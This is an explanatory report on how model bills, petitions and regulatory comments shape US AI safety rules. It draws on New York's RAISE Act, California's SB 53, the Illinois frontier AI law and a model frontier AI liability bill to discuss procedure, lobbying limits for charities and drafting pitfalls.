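# Model Bills and Regulatory Comments as Tools for Shaping AI Safety Rules

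## What model bills and regulatory comments are

A model bill is a complete draft law that people outside a legislature write for legislators to introduce, either as written or with changes. A regulatory comment is a written submission to a government agency about a rule or policy the agency is considering. Both let people who hold no office propose wording to officials. American lawyers, trade associations, unions and campaign groups have used them for generations on subjects such as sales contracts and air pollution, and in the past few years have also used them on artificial intelligence.

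Model bills are meant to shape statutes, which elected legislators pass, while regulatory comments usually address rules (also called regulations), which agencies issue under powers given to them by statute.

Most AI statutes have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators usually identify these companies by the computing power used to train their models, and sometimes by revenue too. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, found that the state laws share a core: developers must publish a safety framework and must assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Several federal drafts are competing, and the main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override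 state law.

### From idea to statute

Anyone may write a federal bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. *How Our Laws Are Made* (Sullivan, 2007), the House Parliamentarian's guide, bases the public's ability to propose bills on the First Amendment right to petition. A constituent or citizens' group sends a proposal to a member, who may introduce it unchanged or redraft it, possibly with help from the Legislative Counsel, the chamber's professional drafters. The White House and federal agencies also send Congress finished bills, which a senior committee member often introduces. A member can write "by request" after their name to show that the idea came from someone else, usually the President or a Cabinet officer. The label is optional, so a bill can contain a lobbyist's wording without any indication of its source.

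A House member introduces a bill by signing it and dropping it into a wooden box called the "hopper", and needs nobody's permission. In the Congress of 2005–2006, members introduced 10,558 bills across the two chambers. The Speaker then sends each House bill to one or more committees, where most bills stop. A committee that wants to move a bill asks the relevant agencies for their views, holds hearings and meets for "markup", where members amend the text. At this stage, outside drafters get a second chance to influence the bill by testifying and giving friendly members wording for amendments, and their opponents do the same.

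A bill that leaves committee goes to a floor vote and then through similar stages in the other chamber, and both chambers must pass identical text. The President can sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. If the President does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law if Congress is still in session and dies if Congress has adjourned. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, every two years. A member will have to reintroduce any federal AI bill from 2026 that has not passed by early January 2027.

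State legislatures work much like Congress, with a governor in the President's place, and California is unusually open about who wrote what. Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that in California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the idea or the language. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator. Because California's official bill analyses can name the outside sponsor, researchers can count sponsored bills. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that from 1993 to 2014, 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass after the study matched them with similar unsponsored ones, though matching cannot fully rule out that groups pick ideas that are already likely to pass. The counts still show that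 outsiders routinely supply ideas or language for bills in the most populous state.

### From statute to rule

An agency can make rules only on matters where a statute authorizes it to. Congress sometimes orders a rule by a deadline. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) explains that, more often, the agency surveys its field and picks its own priorities, under pressure from accidents, lawsuits, presidential directives and petitions. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA; text published by the National Archives), the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, gives any interested person the right to petition for a new rule, an amendment or a repeal. Petitioners can attach full draft wording, which makes a petition the closest equivalent in rulemaking to a model bill.

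Before proposing a rule, the agency may publish an advance notice to ask whether and how it should regulate. Commenters at this stage can still argue against having any rule. If the planned rule has large economic effects or raises important policy questions, the agency must estimate its costs and benefits, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft. The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, along with its legal authority, its reasoning and usually the full regulatory text. Comments go into the docket, the public file of the proceeding. The comment period generally lasts 30 to 60 days but can last 180 or more for complicated rules.

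An agency must base a final rule on the record of comments, data, expert opinion and facts, not on how many people wrote in for or against it. A mass comment campaign, in which one group gets thousands of people to send the same letter, therefore carries less legal weight than its size suggests. A single letter can carry a great deal of weight if it contains new data or a strong legal objection. Lawyers call a comment "significant" when it raises a point so important that a court expects the agency to answer it.

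After the comment period closes, the agency can drop the rule, adopt it as proposed or change it. It can make minor changes, and changes that are a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, without another round of comments, but for a major change it may need to issue a second proposal and take comments again. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, responds to the major criticisms, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Congress can void the rule by passing a resolution that the President signs. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge checks whether the agency kept within its statute, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons.

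Agencies can skip much of this process. The APA lets them forgo advance comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as an emergency exception. Some agencies then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that the current administration stretches such exceptions to deregulate quickly. They cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31% of final rules from 20 January to 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. They also cite an estimate that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim rules they had issued since the early 1990s, so people who commented on those rules may never have had an answer. Some judges have objected, and in 2026 a federal district court threw out parts of a rule on immigration appeals that the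 Justice Department had presented as internal procedure. The government has appealed.

### Four invitations that look alike

Government bodies ask for written views in several ways, which often use the same website and the same kind of deadline but have quite different legal consequences.

| Invitation | Who issues it | What can follow | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | An agency | A binding rule | Yes, for significant comments |
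| Request for information | An agency or White House office | A report, a plan, a later proposal, or nothing | None |
| Draft policy statement | An agency | A non-binding account of how the agency reads the law | Normally none |
| Discussion draft | Legislators | A bill | None |

The Commerce Department used the first route in September 2024, when it proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. An agency has to respond to comments when it issues a final rule, but generally not if it lets the proposal lapse.

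A request for information asks for public input without proposing anything binding. In February 2025 the White House science office asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. The administration published the plan that July and had no obligation to explain which suggestions it had adopted or why.

Draft policy statements cause the most confusion because they can look much like proposed rules. In July 2026 the FTC (2026), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments by the end of the month on a statement about AI companies that distort the accuracy of their systems' answers. In the draft, the FTC argued that federal law preempts conflicting state AI laws. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment, so the FTC did not owe commenters the procedure required for rules. The statement alone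 would create no new legal obligations, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC (2026) still filed comments on the closing day and denied that the FTC has any authority to preempt state law. Such a comment warns the agency of the arguments it will face in court. A judge who finds that a "statement" binds people in practice can still treat it as a rule that needed the full procedure.

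The Administrative Procedure Act does not govern Congress, so it does not cover feedback on a discussion draft of a bill. On 4 June 2026 two House members published a draft of the Great American AI Act to gather reactions before formally introducing it, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

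Seven weeks after the draft, the same members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society with improving it. Fathom, a group that wants independent organisations to verify AI safety, also thanked the members for incorporating improvements. Peters and Fathom both back the bill, so their praise is weak evidence about whose comments changed what. Lori Trahan, the Democratic lead, is still reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte, the Republican lead, has not agreed to the changes.

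### Who does the writing

The best-known producer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association that brings conservative state lawmakers together with companies. Its *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers seven model policies. One, the Right to Compute Act, would make government justify restrictions on the lawful use of computing power. A 2025 Montana law inspired the act, so a state's law can also become a model for other states.

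Uniform law bodies work more slowly and with less partisanship. The main one, the Uniform Law Commission, is made up of lawyers appointed by the states to draft acts that every state can adopt. Its Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, now law in nearly every state, allows software agents to form contracts without human review, so it is directly relevant to AI agents that buy and sell.

The human resources software firm Workday has promoted model bills on AI in employment decisions. Legislators have introduced versions in at least 11 states, according to *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, published by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union. CWA lists these bills under "bad legislation" and argues that they do little to protect workers. Despite its title, the CWA document sets out criteria for a good law and leaves the full drafting to others. Anthropic, an AI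 developer, likewise published a transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to lawmakers. Such papers can shape a statute, but they are not model bills because legislators could not introduce them as written.

Trade groups often try to stop or narrow bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill in committee in 2026 and then asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed it anyway, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Safety organisations use the same methods to support bills. For example, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's S.B. 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

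Critics of any of these groups often allege regulatory capture, meaning that lawmakers or regulators end up serving the industry they regulate. An outside draft does not prove capture, since a legislator may borrow text on its merits. Researchers look for text reuse, meaning wording that two documents share, and then try to work out the counterfactual, meaning what the law would have contained without the group's involvement.

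### Consultation in the EU, the UK and China

Only the European Commission can, as a rule, propose EU legislation. A campaign group therefore cannot have a sympathetic member of the European Parliament introduce its bill. It can instead lobby the Commission before it makes a proposal, or suggest amendments to parliamentarians and national governments afterward. The Commission promises in its guidelines to hold 12 weeks of public consultation on major initiatives, but commenters have no general right to sue if it ignores their arguments. The EU used a process closer to joint drafting for its Code of Practice covering the most capable AI models. Independent experts chaired the groups that wrote the code, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts.

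British ministers control most of Parliament's time, so an outside group's text is usually introduced as a private member's bill, which seldom passes without government support. Many consultations are voluntary, but when the government does consult, courts require it to do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and consider the responses conscientiously. This is less demanding than the American duty to answer significant points in writing.

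China's national legislature publishes draft laws for comment, normally for at least 30 days, and ministries do the same with many regulations. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, released draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued a looser version that July, which exempted research that does not reach the public. It did not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot trace the changes to particular submissions. Commenters also could not challenge the final rules in court for ignoring their submissions. Chinese scholars write model laws too. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a draft AI law in 2023.

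## Choosing between a bill, a comment and both

A group that wants an AI safety rule can propose a bill, submit a comment or do both. The choice depends mostly on whether an agency already has power over the matter, whether it has an open proceeding, whether the group wants a new duty or a better version of an existing one, and how much time, staff and access the group has. These questions are best considered in that order because an early answer can make later ones irrelevant. Companies that want to soften or block a rule face the same questions. Charities must also consider that US tax law caps their spending on bills but not on comments.

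### Does an agency already have the power?

An agency cannot adopt a suggestion that its statute does not allow. Reading an old statute broadly to cover a new technology has also become riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo that judges must decide what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply, and on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

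Sometimes an agency's existing power is enough. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* describes rules for chatbots and automated phone lines that the city's consumer protection agency proposed in October 2026. A business would be presumed to be engaging in a deceptive trade practice if its system offered no specified way to reach a human. In other cases, not even a new rule is needed. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that the state send developers' confidential reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

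A regulatory comment usually can't change California's frontier AI rules, because the state's law gives the agency that oversees it no broad rulemaking power, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, so getting California to match New York's deadline would take a bill.

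### Is a proceeding open?

If an agency has the power to make a rule and has published a proposal, a comment is the obvious tool. If it has not published a proposal, a group can petition for a rule and attach draft text. A federal agency has to answer a petition within a reasonable time, but it can refuse, and courts seldom overturn a refusal.

An agency can also skip public comment. The "good cause" exception applies when advance comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Hart-Curran and Kranz cite the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives the example of an air safety rule needed immediately after a crash investigation. Another exemption covers grants, benefits and contracts. The health department promised in 1971 not to use it, but withdrew that promise in March 2025.

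How people can respond depends on which exception the agency uses. An interim final rule takes comments only after it is issued. A direct final rule, meant for rules the agency considers uncontroversial, takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. If an adverse comment arrives, the agency generally withdraws the rule and starts again with an ordinary proposal, so a short, specific objection can have more effect here than a long comment on another kind of rule. If the agency issues a final rule without any comment period, the remaining options are a lawsuit by someone the rule harms or action by Congress.

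Minovi and Choiniere (2025), in *Access Denied*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the Trump administration's first six months. The agencies skipped notice and comment for 182 of them, which is the source of the 31% figure that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite. That figure covers only those six agencies, and it measures how often the public had no say beforehand, not how often agencies broke the law. Skipping comment was also common before 2025. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. A group choosing a route will probably get a comment period but cannot count on one, especially when an agency wants to repeal something.

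### A new duty, or a better version of an old one?

Rules can define terms, set forms and deadlines, and fill gaps in a statute. They generally cannot raise the statute's penalties or extend it to companies that legislators left out. New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, shows roughly what rules can and cannot change.

The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It creates an office to administer the law inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. Section 1429 of the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, authorizes the office to adopt regulations "as needed" and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident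 or send the office their safety frameworks.

According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would go further, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. It would cover any developer that had spent over $1 billion on its models in three years, and it would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. The fines and wider coverage would need legislation, and the audits probably would too. The office can arguably require the quarterly reports already, since section 1429 mentions extra reporting. A group that cared mainly about those reports could ask the office to require them now and keep the bill as a fallback. Developers would probably object that reports on research go beyond the Act's purpose.

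Opponents of heavier regulation can use the same power. Section 1422 lets the office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's if it is at least substantially equivalent. Once such a standard exists, a developer that wants to file under one set of rules could press the office to accept it, and the Act would not need to be amended.

### How a bill creates a later comment period

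When a statute delegates rulemaking, legislators settle the outline and an agency writes the details. New York's administrative procedure law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule in the State Register, the state's weekly gazette, take comments for at least 60 days and publish an assessment of them, with an exception for emergencies. Groups and companies that lost an argument in the legislature can therefore try again on the details.

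The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has apparently not started that round. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, would be its deputy director. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from after mid-November 2026, describes a registration portal and official guidance but mentions no proposed regulation. That is decent evidence that none existed, since a guide for developers would probably mention one. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

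Large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The statute requires these only "every three months" or on another schedule that the office agrees to, and the guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter. Guidance like this can come out without a comment period, so anyone who waits for a formal proposal may find some practical questions already answered.

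Delegation is risky for the people who ask for it. The office may write weak rules or none, because "as needed" leaves the decision to the office, and a later governor can appoint people who dislike the law. Putting everything in the statute avoids these risks but writes into law technical details, such as a computing threshold, that may become outdated. The Act provides one way back to the legislature, because from January 2028 the office must report every year and include any changes to the law that it recommends. Persuading the office to recommend an amendment may be easier than finding legislators to propose one unprompted.

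A bill can also affect how rules are enforced. New York City's pending POWERS Act would let consumers and some nonprofits sue over unlawful business practices. If it passes in its current form, a breach of the city's chatbot rules could support such a suit, so anyone commenting on those rules would have good reason to follow the bill.

### Before the proposal appears

Agencies do much of their thinking before the public sees a draft. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied this stage for 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air emissions from different industries. The EPA's docket indexes for these rules list many contacts from years before the proposals. Law students coded every entry by date, type and sender.

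The EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it published the proposal. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 written exchanges came from the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts and public interest groups had 0.7.

Public interest groups did a little better once a proposal was out. They filed 2.4 comments per rule, about 4% of the total, while industry filed 35, or 81%. Industry commented on all 90 rules and public interest groups on 48% of them. Of the significant changes that followed, 83% weakened the proposal, though the study does not show how much each change mattered.

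Two features of the law encourage people to try to influence a rule before it is proposed. An agency that makes a major change after publishing a proposal may have to propose the rule again, so staff try to settle the main questions first. Officials also generally do not have to record contacts made before the proposal, though later contacts usually belong in the public file. Wagner and colleagues repeat a corporate official's account of spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with supporting data, in effect a model bill for an agency. The official described giving it to the EPA before the agency had properly begun work on the rule, and said it had "a tremendous impact".

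The EPA did not have to log early contacts, so its log is incomplete, although former staff told the researchers that they recorded contacts without favouring any side. The number of contacts does not measure their influence, and nobody can know what the EPA would have proposed without them. Air toxics rules are also an unusually strong case, because the statute required the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants. The EPA therefore had to ask companies how their plants worked, and nearly half of the early contacts began with such requests.

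AI regulators are in a similar position, however. Developers know far more than any state office about what their unreleased models can do, and DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September. Unlike many environmental groups, which knew little about how boat factories and coke ovens worked, safety groups have some technical knowledge to offer. They will have to offer it early, because otherwise the office will learn mainly from the companies.

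Some opportunities to shape a rule before its formal proposal are public. Federal agencies list planned rules twice a year in the Unified Agenda, and the White House office that reviews draft rules has long met outside groups on request. New York's gambling regulators published draft rules in March, including a ban on using AI to customise bets and bonuses, and received dozens of comments. The formal proposal came months later with its own 60-day comment period, according to ProPublica's *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. The state's Department of Financial Services similarly circulated changes to its cybersecurity rules in 2022 before formally proposing them, and it may well do the same for AI.

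An early meeting does not replace a comment, because courts usually refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency during the comment period. In a 2004 case over an air toxics rule, environmental groups lost several challenges for that reason.

### Time, staff and access

One expert can write a competent comment in a few weeks. A bill needs a legislator willing to sponsor it, a lawyer to redraft it as amendments arrive, and people who can testify and answer opponents for months or years. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the law takes effect 18 months later, and the first rules under it will come after that.

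Access to policymakers matters a great deal for a bill and for talks with regulators before they propose a rule, but less for a comment, since anyone can file one. A small group with good evidence and few connections will usually do best to comment on its own and join a coalition for any bill. Large developers and trade associations can afford to pursue bills and comments at once, and usually do.

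### What US tax law lets charities do

Many AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of their work. Because that phrase is vague, most charities can choose fixed spending limits instead, under section 501(h). The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $62,500, a quarter of the limit, on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that goes far over for several years can lose its exemption.

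Under federal tax rules for charities, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which includes bills in Congress, state legislatures and city councils. Treasury regulations exclude the actions of executive and administrative agencies, so commenting on a proposed rule is generally not lobbying, and neither is asking supporters to comment. But if a charity writes to officials who help shape legislation, and its main purpose is to win support for a particular bill, the letter can count as lobbying even if it is filed in an agency's docket. Some answers to requests for information could count as lobbying for this reason, since those requests often invite ideas for new laws.

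Promoting a model bill to legislators is direct lobbying even if nobody has introduced the bill, because the regulations treat a specific proposal as legislation. If a charity sends a draft to a state senator and recommends introducing it, the staff time spent preparing the draft for that purpose also counts as lobbying. There are two exceptions. A charity can publish nonpartisan research that reaches a conclusion if the research presents the facts fully and fairly, is distributed widely and does not directly urge readers to act. A report that includes model text may qualify, but a bare draft with a cover letter would not. A charity can also give technical advice if a legislative committee, rather than a single member, asks for it in writing.

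Groups that expect to lobby heavily often set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which has no lobbying cap but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety used its sister organisation to lobby for S.B. 1047. Companies and trade associations have no cap either, though businesses cannot deduct what they spend on influencing federal or state legislation.

Lobbying registration rules are separate from the tax code's rules on lobbying. The federal disclosure law can cover private talks with senior officials about a rule, but it exempts written comments that respond to a published notice. New York's lobbying law also covers attempts to influence state regulations, but it exempts participation on the public record. A group that meets with DIGIT's staff before a rule is proposed may have to register, even though the tax code does not treat the meeting as lobbying.

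### Matching the situation to the tool

| Situation | Tool | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| No agency has power over the matter | Model bill | Slow, and needs a legislator to carry it |
| An agency has proposed a rule | Comment | The main choices may already be made |
| An agency has the power but has proposed nothing | Petition with draft text, and early meetings | The agency can refuse; lobbying registration may apply |
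| A new law delegates details, as the RAISE Act does | Early contact, then a comment | Guidance may settle some details first |
| The aim is higher penalties or wider coverage | Model bill | Opponents can amend it too |
| The duty is new and its technical details will change | Bill that delegates rulemaking, then a comment | A later administration may write weak rules |
| A direct final rule is pending | Prompt, specific objection | It must arrive before the deadline |
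| An interim rule is already in force | Late comment, or a lawsuit if there is harm | The agency may never finalise the rule |
| A charity is close to its lobbying limit | Comment, or nonpartisan research | Promoting a bill in either one can count as lobbying |

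## Drafting a model bill clause by clause

American bills usually follow a similar order, from findings and definitions to duties, enforcement and an effective date. Drafters tend to make a different kind of mistake in each part.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a useful bill to work through. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for any state to adopt. The bill would extend product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective goods cause, to the most capable AI models. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is a useful contrast because it limits governments instead of developers.

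Three enacted laws show which options legislators chose: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the final text of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026.

| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
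|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
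| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

### Findings

Findings are statements of fact and purpose at the front of a bill. They create no duties, but they explain the problem to legislators and can later help judges interpret unclear wording. One finding in the liability bill is that frontier developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. That supports holding the developers liable rather than the smaller companies that build on their models. Another finding ties the bill to the state's traditional power to protect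 health and safety, in case someone challenges the bill as unconstitutional.

Longer findings give both judges and opponents more text to cite. In its findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. That helps anyone who later wants to widen the law, but a small developer could also cite it as proof that legislators left such companies out on purpose.

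A common error is to put a rule in the findings. The findings in ALEC's model bill would limit any government restriction on lawful computing to what is necessary for a compelling purpose. The operative section repeats the rule but describes the restrictions as ones that infringe "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read those words as a condition, so that a city would have to justify only restrictions that infringe one of those rights, or as a description of all restrictions on lawful computing, so that a city would have to justify every one. Stating the rule once, in the operative section, avoids the problem.

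### Definitions

The liability bill relies mainly on definitions. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so the bill defines a frontier AI model as one, even though it is intangible, can learn and may reach customers as an online service. Harmful outputs count as the product of the model whether or not anyone foresaw them. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously. This technique keeps a bill short because it relies on a large body of existing case law. It also makes each state's existing damages caps and time limits apply.

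The bill defines a frontier AI model as one that can handle tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could, if it ran without meaningful human control, cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the definition is based on capability, it does not become outdated when developers learn to build strong models with less computing power. But companies cannot easily tell in advance whether their models meet it, and including "severe psychological harm" could extend the definition to many ordinary chatbots.

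The three states count computing operations instead. A developer knows that number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger and can miss capable models trained efficiently. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

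A single defined term can remove most of a law's effect. Several state bills on AI in hiring, including versions that Workday has promoted, cover a tool only if it makes a decision or is a "controlling factor" in making it. Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants, and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications with the highest scores and chooses whom to interview. The software has in practice rejected 950 people, but the employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision and that the software was not a controlling factor. If that argument succeeds, the bill's requirements for audits, notices and appeals don't apply, because they all depend on that definition. The employer is also the first to judge whether the bill covers its tool, often with nobody checking.

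Drafters have a reason to describe an AI system's role in a decision narrowly, since a loose phrase could cover a spreadsheet. Colorado's 2024 AI law used "substantial factor", defined as something an AI system generates that assists a decision and could alter its outcome. That wording would cover an AI system that helps a recruiter screen 1,000 job applicants. To test such a term, drafters can ask what a company would have to change to fall outside it. If having a recruiter click "approve" is enough, the definition is too narrow.

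California's whistleblower protections have a similar weakness. They apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Illinois copied the definition but also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith.

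Drafters also leave terms undefined or define them twice. New York's law fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but it defines only large frontier *developers*. The Illinois law has the same undefined term in the same place, probably because its drafters copied the passage. California defines "critical safety incident" in two legal codes, and only the whistleblower definition covers the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) when the sole damage is to property. An employee can therefore qualify for whistleblower protection by working to prevent a theft that the company would not have to report.

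### Who is covered

The liability bill treats the developer of a frontier AI model as its manufacturer. A company counts as a developer if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The bill puts the 10^26 threshold in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The threshold has little effect, because a company whose model meets the bill's capability definition of a frontier model qualifies without reaching it. A drafter who wanted the threshold to protect small companies would have to replace "or" with "and".

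Several companies may handle a model before it injures someone. If one trained the base model and another greatly improved it, both are manufacturers. A developer is not a manufacturer if it proves that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm (the legal term for a close enough causal link). Routine fine-tuning is not substantial alteration, nor is any change that the developer should have known its release would enable.

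This exception would rarely help companies that publish their model weights, because they can foresee that someone will remove the safety training. Supporters can answer that these companies chose to give up control. Opponents can reply that the rule would discourage open release, which researchers and small firms depend on.

The three states sort frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. All of them must publish a basic report on each new model and report safety incidents, but only large developers must publish a full safety framework. This spares small companies the heavier paperwork. But a start-up with billions from investors and few sales stays in the lighter tier, because the test is based on the previous year's revenue. All three laws also contain a common mistake. They require every frontier developer to report incidents but fine only the large ones for failing to. By the January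 2026 count, OpenAI was the only known large developer, so xAI had to report incidents but faced no fine if it didn't.

A bill must also define its geographic reach. New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The liability bill would apply if the harm occurred in the state, if people could access the model there, or if the developer regularly did business there. On the last ground alone, a state court could apply the law to an injury with no other link to the state, which would invite a constitutional challenge.

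### Duties

California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure over technical standards. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, such as how it sets danger thresholds for a model's capabilities and how it secures unreleased weights. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, and New York requires detail on how they "handle" them, but neither law names a test that a developer must run. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the difference in wording may have no practical effect, though "handle" may modestly signal that regulators expect working procedures.

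The states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a weak framework that covers all ten topics is probably lawful, which rewards vague promises. A drafter can reduce this problem by setting a minimum, such as requiring the developer to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. California may be moving that way. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards for developers. Such standards have to be precise, however. Governor Kathy Hochul faulted the first text of the RAISE Act for lacking specificity, as DWT reported.

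Illinois added an annual outside audit of whether large developers comply with the framework section. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report with redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials from freedom of information requests. Its drafters apparently expected officials to have these reports, and could have provided for that with one sentence granting access.

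Apart from a duty to keep records, the liability bill gives developers no direct instructions. Courts would decide whether a model was defective under the existing doctrines of manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn, and would also consider three sets of factors:

- **Control:** whether people could understand, direct and stop the model in time to prevent the harm. A stop button that operators could not realistically use would not be enough to clear the developer.
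- **Protocols:** whether the companies had reasonable safety and security measures, including protection of the weights and safeguards against misuse.
- **Testing:** whether the developer's checks before release were rigorous and independent enough, and whether it tested again after significant upgrades.

A developer must keep records of all this for at least six years after release. If it cannot produce them, the court may infer that they would have counted against it. Matching the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer. These factors can adapt as safety practice improves, and they give developers reason to take more care as their models become more dangerous. But a developer learns whether it tested enough only after someone is hurt, and courts in different states may disagree.

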